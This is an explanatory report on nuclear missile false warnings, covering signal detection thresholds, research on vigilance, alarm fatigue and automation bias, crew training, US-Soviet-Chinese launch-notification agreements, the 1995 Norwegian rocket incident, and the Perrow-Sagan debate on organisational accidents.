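*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that two quantities determine how often each outcome occurs. Sensitivity (d′) is how well the crew can tell attacks from harmless events. The decision threshold, or criterion, is how much evidence the crew requires before it reports an attack. A second kind of sensor can raise sensitivity. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks, and lowering it does the opposite.

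Suppose a crew sums up the evidence for an attack in a single score. Harmless events score 0 on average and real attacks score 3. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 3. The crew judges 1,000 harmless events a year.

| Score needed to report an attack | Chance of recognising a real attack | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real, if one event in 10,000 is an attack |
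|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | About 1 | 1 in 28 |
| 2 | 84% | About 23 | 1 in 270 |
| 1 | 98% | About 159 | 1 in 1,600 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 1 nearly doubles the chance of recognising an attack but produces more than a hundred times as many false alarms. Nearly all alarms are false at any of these thresholds because attacks are so rare.

The best threshold depends on how likely an attack is and how much each error costs. If p is the chance that an event is an attack, the crew should report one when:

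(probability of the evidence if there is an attack) ÷ (probability of the evidence if there is none) > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If p is one in 10,000 and both errors are equally harmful, an alarm is justified only when the evidence is about 10,000 times as likely in an attack as without one. If a miss is 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, that greater harm offsets the rarity of attacks. The best threshold in the example is then 1.5, which catches 93% of attacks and gives about 67 false alarms a year.

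The harm a false alarm does depends on what it sets off. A missile display conference takes a few minutes of the duty officers' time, so they can call one on weak evidence. Launching missiles on a false alarm would be catastrophic. The three American conferences in effect set a higher threshold of evidence for each more serious step.

### Rare targets and long watches

An officer who dismissed every known American warning from 1960 to 1980 would have been right every time. Experiments show that this kind of experience strongly affects people.

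In visual search experiments, participants report whether an image contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which reducing the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%.

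Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, participants' thresholds for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity hardly changed. The shift was larger when participants were told after every trial whether they were right, probably because they kept hearing that there was no target. Radiologists and airport security officers did not differ significantly from novices.

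The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report the largest shifts. Most of the experiments put targets in 2–5% of trials, and few went below 1%, so they provide little direct evidence about an event as rare as a nuclear attack.

American warning crews received feedback much like that in the experiments. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held more than 3,700 routine display conferences, and none of the events was an attack. That probably raised their thresholds for judging an event to be an attack, although this is an extrapolation from experiments in which people looked at pictures.

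Long watches can also reduce detection. Norman Mackworth observed during the Second World War that radar operators detected fewer targets the longer they watched, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, date the first major laboratory studies to 1948. This decline is one of the most robust findings in psychology, but Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, write that explaining it remains a central problem.

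When people detect fewer targets as a watch goes on, they may have become less able to tell targets from other things, or they may only be demanding more evidence before reporting one. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* discusses the second explanation. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that the detection rate alone cannot distinguish the two, because either would lower it. Shorter shifts should help a tired officer but may do little for one who has stopped expecting an attack.

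Petrov worked 12-hour shifts, but unlike Mackworth's operators, he had a computer to detect launches and sound the alarm. So fatigue was more likely to affect how carefully he judged an alarm than whether he noticed it.

### When most alarms are false

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on the cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore alarms after many false ones. The 256 participants worked in a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm system flagged 80% of the faulty products but also 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty products so that between 10% and 90% of the alarms were real.

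The table shows what participants did when only 10% of the alarms were real.

| Experiment | Participants, all groups | Could they check an alarm? | Usual response when 10% of alarms were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No | Acted on about 16% of alarms in the second half |
| 2 | 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | Checked almost every alarm |
| 3 | 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | Checked most alarms |
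| 4 | 60 | Yes, but they had an extra task | Ignored most alarms |

Being able to check an alarm almost removed the cry-wolf effect. In the second experiment, participants in the 10% group made the right decision on 98% of alarms. But checking took time from their other work. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were real, participants completed about 61 orders for chemicals, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

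These results support SAC's decision after June 1980 to check direct sensor data before alerting its bombers, instead of alerting them on any warning. Manzey and colleagues recommend acting on every alarm only where operators cannot check alarms and a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. Airline pilots, for example, usually have to obey a collision-avoidance alarm. SAC's officers could check warnings, so the new instruction was better.

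The fourth experiment is less reassuring because participants went back to ignoring alarms when they had several urgent tasks at once, and an attack would also give officers several urgent tasks. The percentages themselves do not apply to missile warning, since the participants were students who had five seconds to respond to each alarm and could earn only small bonuses.

Frequent false alarms slow people's responses in some workplaces but not in others. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) reports that between 85% and 99.4% of hospital alarms are invalid, and that nurses respond more slowly to real emergencies as a result. But in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) found no such effect among air traffic controllers. They examined 497 alerts about aircraft on conflicting paths,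 of which 47% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to real ones, and often acted before the alert sounded, probably because they were already following the aircraft. Warning officers might also stay responsive if they regularly check the sensor data rather than wait for an alarm.

### When the machine is usually right

Crews may also trust reliable equipment too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. According to *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, people who become complacent about a reliable machine check it less, especially when they are busy and its performance never varies.

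*The Development of Overtrust* describes an experiment in which participants imagined a 28-day jungle trip while a robot fed their pet. They rated their trust in the robot at 5.0 out of 10 at the start, then at 7.2, 7.5 and 7.8 after the first, second and third weeks. The robot then malfunctioned, and trust fell to 3.4, below its starting level.

This pattern is relevant to both of the senators' worries. The message checks that NORAD added after June 1980 should have made false warnings rarer, but they would also have made any that got through more convincing, and officers would have had less practice at doubting them. A single obvious failure can then make people distrust the warnings. By the evening of 6 June 1980, officers at SAC had seen three false warnings in ten days, so they would have had good reason to disbelieve their screens if a real attack had come the next morning.

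### What the crews are known to have practised

Declassified records of the American false warnings contain little about how crews trained to judge a warning. Brown told Carter that starting the bombers' engines was "frequently practiced as part of our training", but this doesn't show whether duty officers rehearsed the decision that led to it. The drills of the missile attack conference, which began in 1977, gave senior officials some practice. In October 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was analysing weaknesses in how people and computers worked together at NORAD.

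Soviet radar computers had a training mode, and simulated data from it caused the false alarm of January 1978. The accounts of the 1983 alarm by Forden, Podvig and their colleagues concentrate on equipment and command procedures. Training manuals or Russian sources may contain much more about crew training. The evidence below on training methods comes from laboratories, airports and hospitals, so applying it to missile warning is an extrapolation.

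### Drills and surprise targets

If people miss targets because they do not expect them, trainers can add artificial ones. Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that the system immediately notifies screeners when they have found an artificial threat. American screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training.

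Becker and colleagues tested the idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with a known target to 250 ordinary ones helped them find more of the ordinary targets, without a detectable increase in false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 students, the share of targets found rose from 68% to 76%.

The benefit was narrow. Sixty-seven other students looked for both a T and an O. When all the extra targets were of one kind, the students became no better at finding the other, possibly because they looked first at shapes that resembled the usual extra target, as eye tracking showed. A warning crew that only rehearses a massive raid might therefore get no better at recognising a small attack. Its drills should also include the senators' case, a computer fault followed by a real launch.

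In other studies, making targets more frequent also increased false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also led to more false alarms. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling medical images missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms when researchers increased the share of known positive cases from 20% to 50%. False alarms were so rare in Becker's experiments that a small increase would have been hard to see. Frequent simulated attacks are therefore likely to make a crew somewhat quicker to believe a false warning.

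The same trade-off affects certification. If examiners count only the attacks that a crew recognises, the crew can pass by calling everything an attack, so the test must include harmless events and faulty data. It must also be long, because a crew that recognises 84% of attacks still has about a one-in-six chance of recognising all the attacks in a test that includes only ten.

### False attacks near live systems

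A surprise drill is most realistic when it appears on the screens the crew uses every day. This is fairly safe at an airport, where a fake image of a gun on a baggage scanner delays one bag. At NORAD in November 1979, fighters and the President's airborne command post took off because test data had appeared on the live screens.

Frequent surprise drills could also teach crews to dismiss a real attack. If a crew faced one simulated raid a week and a real attack came once a century, there would be 5,200 drills for every attack, and an officer who saw missiles on the screen would reasonably assume it was another drill. The crew would therefore need to complete every step before learning whether the attack was real, while a safeguard outside the room blocked its messages from reaching bombers or other command posts. If that safeguard failed, the drill would send them a false warning.

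Simulating realistic attacks on separate equipment, as NORAD did with its software tests after 1980, avoids the risk that an exercise on live screens will alert nuclear forces. It costs money and takes officers away from their posts, and they know when they enter the simulator that no attack is real. Much of the surprise remains if they do not know whether the next event will be an attack, a harmless launch or a computer fault. For missile warning, separate equipment is the better choice because the extra realism of a live screen is not worth the risk.

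### Checklists, second opinions and reporting errors

Warning crews could use a checklist of questions based on the clues that exposed the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, such as whether the sensors are working and whether they have detected anything.

A list of only reasons for doubt would make officers more likely to dismiss a real attack, so it should also include evidence that would confirm one. To deal with the senators' case, it could include having one officer look for the fault while another keeps watching the sensors. Some judgements are hard to write down. Petrov relied partly on a gut feeling, according to *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*.

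A second person can catch a mistake, but the evidence for this is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting artificial cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. A second reader is expensive, however. A second officer is more useful with a different source of data.

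Rewards and punishments also shift the threshold for reporting a target. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when finding them earned a larger reward than finding common ones, although rarity still had the stronger effect. Caruso and colleagues, however, describe a mammogram experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made participants too ready to report cancer. Commanders therefore encourage misses when they punish false alarms, and overreaction when they punish only misses.

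Officers who fear punishment may also hide mistakes. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him over his paperwork after he correctly rejected the 1983 alarm, which is unlikely to have encouraged others to speak up. Protecting people who report errors means some careless ones will escape punishment, but it gives trainers real faults to use in drills. NORAD had few to draw on because, before June 1980, it kept no records of the false data its computers and communications equipment produced.

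## Agreements and centres for exchanging warning data

Training can help officers judge their own screens, but they cannot learn from it why another country's bombers have started their engines or why a rocket is climbing over the Arctic. The other government has to tell them, by announcing a launch in advance, sharing its live warning data, or explaining an event once it has begun. From 1971, Washington and Moscow tried all three. Advance notices have lasted best, but they would not have helped in the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, when there was no launch to announce.

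### The 1971 agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Washington on 30 September 1971. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, special working groups prepared the ground for them alongside the main arms-limitation talks. One agreement improved the hotline, the direct teletype link between the two capitals. The other required each government to notify its counterpart:

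- immediately, of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion
- immediately, if its missile warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems or their communications
- in advance, of any planned missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other country

The governments were to send urgent messages mainly by the hotline. They had to report an incident, an unidentified object or interference only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and each government judged that risk for itself.

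This left governments considerable room to stay silent about false warnings. In November 1979, American officers decided in less than six minutes that no attack was under way, so they could argue there had been no risk of war. They could also argue that the warning systems had detected no objects, since the missiles existed only in NORAD's computers. Brezhnev's complaint that month cited press reports, which suggests nobody in Washington had sent him a message.

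The rule on planned launches was also narrow. The Soviet missiles that led to an American threat assessment conference in March 1980 landed in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory, so the agreement probably did not require notice of them.

### Six coded messages

On 30 September 1976 the two governments signed a protocol meant to save time on the hotline. *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (Drennon, 1977), a Pentagon paper for Carter's national security adviser, includes the protocol's text. Each side kept a set of messages agreed in advance. In an emergency it needed to send only the word ATOM and a number, and the recipient would look up the full message.

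| Number | Event | Purpose of the message |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | An accidental or unexplained incident may involve a nuclear explosion | To inform the other side |
| 222 | Warning systems have detected unidentified objects | To ask for an urgent explanation |
| 333 | Somebody or something is interfering with warning systems or their communications | To ask for an urgent explanation |
| 444 | A failed launch has sent an unarmed missile towards or beyond the border | To prevent a misunderstanding |
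| 555 | There has been an unexplained nuclear incident, and the sender might misread the other side's actions | To ask for an urgent explanation |
| 666 | There has been an unexplained nuclear incident, and the other side might misread the sender's actions | To prevent a misunderstanding |

A government that received 222, 333 or 555 had to urgently send any relevant information it had. The protocol took effect on 30 March 1977. It appears to have stayed entirely secret until Carter's presidential library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

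Although the codes shortened messages, the President still had to approve every outgoing American message, either directly or through the secretary of state, the secretary of defense or the national security adviser. The White House then passed the text to the Pentagon, where the deputy director for operations telephoned back to confirm that it was genuine. Drennon estimated that a message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes if the President approved it during a NUCFLASH conference, the conference call used for unexplained launches and nuclear accidents. Translating an official message from Moscow took about ten minutes.

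A question and its answer would therefore have taken at least 15 minutes, plus however long Soviet leaders needed to find out what had happened. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so an answer might just have come in time, but it would have come far too late for a missile from a nearby submarine. When the radar at Mount Hebo reported an incoming missile in October 1979, the event fitted code 222 well, but Odom thought only four or five minutes remained, and sending the question would have taken all of that time.

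The American officers who dealt with the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 also could not have used the hotline on their own. They settled them in missile display and threat assessment conferences, which did not include the President, and would have had to bring in someone more senior before sending a hotline message. Involving the President earlier would have solved this, but it would also have put a false warning in front of the one person who could order a launch.

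The answer to a 222 message would have been weak evidence in any case, because a government that had launched a surprise attack would deny it. A message such as 666, in which the sender explains its own behaviour, avoids part of this problem because it gives the other side an explanation to test, though it cannot prove good intentions. If Washington had told Moscow on 9 November 1979 that it had sent up ten interceptors and a command aircraft because of a computer fault, Soviet officers could have watched to see whether they landed. The wording of 666 did not quite fit a computer fault, because it referred to a "nuclear incident", but an ordinary hotline message would have worked as well.

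### Notice of missile launches

Most rockets that warning systems detect are tests, training shots or space launches, and the launching country knows about them days ahead. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, with a direct link between them for routine notices of planned events. The centres have no live data from warning sensors. The hotline remained the channel for leaders in an emergency.

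The next year, the centres began to handle notices of missile launches under a new agreement. Earlier agreements had covered only some launches of long-range missiles, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*. The new one, signed in Moscow on 31 May 1988, covered every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, wherever it was going. According to *Arms Control and Disarmament Agreements* (2021), each side has to give at least 24 hours' notice through the centres, with the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. The rule came from the draft of a larger arms treaty, and ministers made it a separate agreement only about two weeks before they signed it.

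The 1988 rule closed the gap that the March 1980 launches had exposed. If those missiles came from submarines, as seems likely, under the rule NORAD would have known the day before that they were due to land in Kamchatka. Officers would still have had to check that the missiles were following the announced path, but that is much easier than judging whether an attack has begun.

A notice of a missile test commits a government to a launch area and an impact area. A government that announced a test to make the first missile of an attack look harmless could therefore not use the notice to hide a missile on a different course, or a hundred missiles.

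The agreement binds only two countries and covers only long-range ballistic missiles, so it does not apply to research rockets. The Hague Code of Conduct, which governments adopted in 2002, is wider. Countries that join it agree to announce both ballistic missile launches and space launches, giving the general type of rocket, the planned launch period, the launch area and the direction. Austria is the central contact for these notices. However, the code is a political promise rather than a treaty, and it sets no minimum notice period.

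### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket from the island of Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was larger than any previously launched from the site, and it climbed about 1,500 km, heading towards the North Pole. A Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula, detected it, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm.

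Norway had announced the launch beforehand. Podvig thinks the alarm most likely happened because the notice never reached the radar's operators, and perhaps not the early-warning command centre either. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

The rocket was easy to mistake for an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. Forden and colleagues compared the two flights as they would have appeared on radar. The first two stages of the Black Brant dropped away too low for the radar to detect. The burnt-out third stage then coasted into radar view behind the rocket, at about the same distance and speed as a Trident's discarded first stage would follow the missile. The rocket also ejected its nose cone at a height and speed similar to a Trident's.

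The rocket was alone and flying away from Russia, but it could still cause alarm because its path crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion high on that route could blind the radar just before a larger attack, so officers could interpret a lone missile there as the first step in an attack.

In 2000, Forden and colleagues listed the event among false alarms that had nearly triggered nuclear war. They wrote that President Boris Yeltsin was directly involved in assessing the alarm, and that Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. Russia's satellite data could show that no land-based missiles had left the United States, but could not rule out submarine-launched Tridents. If Tridents had come from the Atlantic, Moscow might have had less than ten minutes' warning after its radars first detected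 them.

Podvig, who co-wrote that article, has since become much more sceptical. Yeltsin announced the day after the launch that he had used his Cheget terminal, the "nuclear suitcase", to talk to military leaders. Podvig found no well-informed and disinterested source to confirm that anyone had activated the terminals on 25 January, and some evidence that officers demonstrated one to Yeltsin a day later. Early press coverage was also unreliable. The Interfax news agency reported that Russian defences had shot the rocket down, but withdrew the story about an hour later. Russia had no missile defences in the area.

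Even if the leaders did confer, the normal procedure would have let them issue only the preliminary command, and no account suggests that they issued it. Podvig's later view of Yeltsin's part in the affair is the better supported one, but it doesn't affect the comparison with a Trident. The radar alarm was probably justified, but it is unclear how far up the chain of command it went.

Norway had met its obligation, but the last step of delivery failed. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), a study by a Russian arms-control specialist who once served in the Soviet air force, describes why that step matters. The Russian system moves from one level of threat to the next automatically. The operator reports separately that a warning has gone out, and can argue that it is an error and should go no further. An operator who has the notice can make that argument in seconds, but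 a notice in another office is no help. An alert about an AI incident that one government sent to another would be just as useless if it didn't reach the people who had to act on it.

### Sharing live data

By the late 1990s, Russia's warning system had large gaps. It had lost a radar station in Latvia after the Soviet Union broke up, and many of its satellites had failed. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that the remaining satellites could watch American missile fields for at most 17 hours a day.

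In September 1998 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that their countries would share warning information. Forden and colleagues describe the early plan for a joint centre in Moscow, where a few American officers would share a room with Russian officers. Each group would have displays from its own warning system and be free to look at the other's.

The United States and Russia tried a version of this over the New Year of 2000. Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that some would treat 2000 as 1900 and fail or produce false data. American and Russian officers kept watch together at an air force base in Colorado Springs, so that missing data or a strange reading on one side would not alarm the other. This showed that the two militaries could keep watch together, but it was an easy test because both governments expected computer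 trouble and neither expected an attack.

In June 2000 Clinton and Yeltsin's successor, Vladimir Putin, signed a memorandum to set up the permanent version, the Joint Data Exchange Center, but it never opened. The two countries were to use it to share data from their warning systems on launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, including some by other countries.

Part of the reason was mistrust that predated the memorandum. Forden and colleagues reported in March 2000 that many knowledgeable Russians suspected the United States of wanting to study their system's weaknesses while doing little to repair them. The two governments were also quarrelling over the war in Kosovo, NATO enlargement and American plans for missile defence. The later delay is usually explained by disputes about taxes and legal liability. That explanation may well be true, but governments usually resolve such disputes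 when they badly want a project.

The officers who most need shared warning data also have the most reason to doubt it, because the other side may have falsified it. Suppose Russian satellites report an American attack while the American display in Moscow shows nothing. The display would be blank in a false alarm, but it would also be blank in a real attack if the Americans had managed to falsify it. With made-up numbers, if they could do so 95% of the time, the blank display would lower the odds of an attack by only 5%. If they could do so only 10% of the time, it would lower the odds by 90%.

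The centre's value therefore depended on how hard it would have been to fool Russian officers with a faked display after they had watched the real one every day for years and compared it with launches their own radars had detected. The CBO proposed a cheaper alternative, which was to send filtered American satellite data to Moscow over a dedicated line. This would have cost about $5 million over five years, but the data would have been easier to fake.

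Russia would have had most reason to trust its own satellites. It had built seven that it had not launched, and the CBO estimated that launching them would cost about $200 million. These satellites would have watched the American missile fields around the clock, but not the oceans, where submarines could launch Trident missiles. Shared American data would have given Russia better coverage of a Trident launch, which was its main worry in 1995.

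### Which message would have helped?

| Event | Notice in advance | Live data from the other side | Explanation once it had begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979, exercise data | None. Nobody had launched anything | Little. American satellites already showed no launches | Useful to Moscow, which had reason to ask why aircraft had taken off |
| June 1980, faulty chip | None | Little, for the same reason | Useful to Moscow, since SAC's alert lasted about half an hour |
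| September 1983, sunlight on clouds | None | Some, if Soviet officers had believed it | Little. Moscow would first have had to reveal the alarm |
| January 1995, research rocket | Probably enough, if it had reached the radar crew | A good deal. It could have shown one rocket from Norway and none at sea | Some, but only if it came within minutes |

Advance notice of launches helps prevent false alarms caused by real rockets, but not those caused by computer faults or sunlight. The lack of a notice might also make a falsely detected launch look more threatening. Live data would have been most useful in 1983 and 1995, when Soviet and Russian officers could not see enough with their own sensors. In 1979 and 1980, American officers ruled out an attack using their own satellites and radars sooner than Moscow could have reassured them.

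In those two American cases, the useful message was an explanation to the Soviet Union. The hotline could have carried one the same day, but Washington took three weeks to answer Brezhnev, so better equipment would not have made much difference. Officials may have had reason to say little, because explaining a false warning also shows an adversary where the warning system is weak, but a short message could have left out the technical details.

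### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Six months later, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Russia had offered to keep its main provisions for a time, the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, and the two countries were not talking.

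In August 2026, the Russian foreign ministry said that Russia still sends launch notices to the United States on a reciprocal basis, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). RT is a Russian state broadcaster, but the claim is plausible because the 1988 agreement never depended on New START. The ministry was rejecting an appeal by the United States and 40 other countries for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. It argued that the appeal was legally unsound and, in any case, meant for countries without a reciprocal notification arrangement.

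The 1971 agreement has no expiry date either, so the duty to report unidentified objects still formally applies. This is weaker evidence of a working channel than a current exchange of messages would be, because a channel also needs people who use it. In 1977, Drennon credited the hotline's speed partly to its operators in Washington and Moscow, who worked together every hour and had built a professional rapport. In 2019, Ryabikhin warned that the lack of contact between the two militaries had made an accidental conflict more likely.

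The 41-country appeal was really aimed at China, which test-fired an intercontinental missile from a submarine on 6 July 2026. The American representative at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva complained that China had not told all the countries concerned, and had given those it did tell at most two hours' notice. China's ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied that the notice had been a goodwill gesture and that the Hague Code was a voluntary commitment, according to CGTN's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026). China has not joined the code. A foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed the appeal as hypocritical the next day, according to Xinhua's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026).

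Two hours' notice of a launch is plenty for a warning crew that receives it, but it leaves almost no time to discover that somebody has not passed the notice on. In 1995, Norway sent its notice well before the launch, yet it apparently failed to reach the people who needed it.

China has one comparable agreement, made with Russia in 2009, under which each country notifies the other of missile launches. In 2020 they extended it for ten years. China has no such agreement with the United States.

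On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), contains no measure on launch notices or warning data. The leaders set no timetable for the dialogue, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A 24-hour launch-notice rule for all three countries would be a modest start, because Russia already exchanges notices with the other two and only the United States and China would have to agree to something new.

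## Whether the organisations learned from their false alarms

NORAD added safeguards after the false warning of November 1979, and seven months later a different part of the system failed. Accident researchers disagree about what a record like this means. Some think certain systems will eventually fail badly, however hard people try to prevent it, while others think a well-run organisation can keep even these systems safe.

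### Why Perrow expected accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the first view after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He counts four failures there in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of the failures alone. Together, the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted.

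Perrow calls this a normal accident. He doesn't mean that such accidents are frequent, only that the possibility is built into the system. Two properties create it:

- Interactive complexity: parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily understand. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is an example.
- Tight coupling: steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

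Perrow's chart of industries puts military early warning near nuclear power plants, among the systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Dams are tightly coupled but simple, while universities are complex but loosely coupled, since they can find a substitute for an absent teacher.

Organisations usually respond to an accident by adding a safeguard. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that this may create new kinds of accident, because every safeguard makes the system more complex.

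NORAD's line checks fit this argument well. They were meant to show that the circuits would work in an attack, and in June 1980 they carried the false missile counts. NORAD's tests in November 1979 and its search for the faulty part on 6 June 1980 were also meant to make the system more reliable, and both produced false warnings.

It is less clear that these were normal accidents in Perrow's sense. He distinguishes normal accidents from component failures, which are far more common and can be prevented. In 1981, GAO judged that the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 were preventable. But the June failure resembled Three Mile Island, because a bad chip, weak error checks and the lack of a display of outgoing messages were minor problems until they combined.

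Also, only part of the system was tightly coupled. A false number on a screen at SAC led bomber crews to start their engines within minutes, but launching a missile required a decision by the President. Perrow's theory therefore explains the false warnings and the alerts better than it predicts a war.

### What reliable organisations do

Around 1990, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) lists the features these researchers thought important: technical expertise, stable processes, a high priority on safety, attention to problems and a willingness to learn. *High reliability organizations* (2019) adds independent channels of communication, continuous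 training, practice with imagined failures, and authority for the people closest to a problem to act on it.

The two schools disagree most directly about redundancy, meaning spare parts, second channels and extra people. High-reliability theorists regard it as protection, but Perrow thinks it can do harm. Leveson and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings, in each joint. Managers launched in cold weather partly because they trusted the second seal to hold if the first failed, but when the first failed, it caused the second to fail too.

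American missile warning provides evidence for both sides. Redundant direct links from the sensors exposed the false data. Forden writes that in three of four well-known false alarms, the decision not to respond came when satellites showed no sign of an attack. But the screens at several command posts were also redundant, and in November 1979 the false raid was more convincing because they all showed it.

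Perrow also argues that tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system, while complex systems need local control, because only the operators can make sense of a strange failure. He doubts that an organisation can have both. The American arrangement came fairly close by letting SAC's duty controller order bomber crews to start their engines while reserving the launch decision for the President. That division worked as long as the local steps were harmless, which depended on how Soviet officers interpreted them.

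### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He deliberately chose a case that favoured the optimists, where high-reliability methods should have worked if they worked anywhere. Leaders had strong reasons to prevent an accidental war, money was plentiful, and the staff were disciplined, highly trained and largely separate from civilian life.

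No accidental nuclear war had occurred, so Sagan examined near misses. The book covers the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed bomber near Thule, Greenland, and, in a chapter called "Learning by Trial and Terror", the false warnings of 1979 and 1980.

Two of the Cuban cases involved false warnings. On 25 October 1962 a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder and shot at it. This set off the wrong alarm at an air base in Wisconsin, the one for the start of a war. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

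Three days later, a radar crew detected a satellite near Cuba just as someone loaded a test tape simulating a missile attack. The crew reported a real attack, and the mistake became clear only when nothing exploded.

The second case suggests that NORAD did not learn from experience, since it mistook test data for a real attack again 17 years later. One reason may be that the false warnings of the Cuban crisis remained, as the National Security Archive notes, virtually unknown for many years.

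Sagan concluded that redundancy, discipline and learning by trial and error "have not produced a safe nuclear arsenal". According to Perrow, Sagan's book also added two explanations to normal accident theory: people in large organisations can take in only part of what is going on, and groups within the organisation protect their own interests. As a result, training was ineffective, staff often failed to learn from accidents, and some of the lessons they did draw were harmful.

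According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan regarded the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 as symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system, while officials blamed a 46-cent chip or a person who had loaded the wrong tape. Both official explanations imply a simple remedy and avoid embarrassing anyone senior. Sagan also found that the State Department had wrongly told the NATO allies that interceptors took off in November 1979 because of an earlier alert, when there had been no such alert.

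The criticism fits what officials said in public better than what they wrote in private. In the Department of Defense's memorandum of 7 June 1980, Brown told Carter that the latest incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". By August the department was also looking for causes other than the chip.

Brown wanted officials to be "brutally honest internally" but to make the repairs "with a minimum of publicity". An organisation can learn in secret, but outsiders then find it hard to tell whether it has. In this case, the Senate and GAO both investigated and published their findings.

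### The replies to Sagan

The *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published an exchange about the book in 1994. Perrow called it "an extraordinary book". La Porte objected that Sagan had set up a straw man. He said that he and his colleagues had described how some unusually safe organisations worked, and had never claimed that the same practices would prevent every accident.

La Porte's objection is fair, because even a good organisation can have an accident. But it also makes the high-reliability view hard to test. If good practices only make accidents rarer, a single failure is weak evidence against the view, and testing it requires someone to specify how rare accidents should be.

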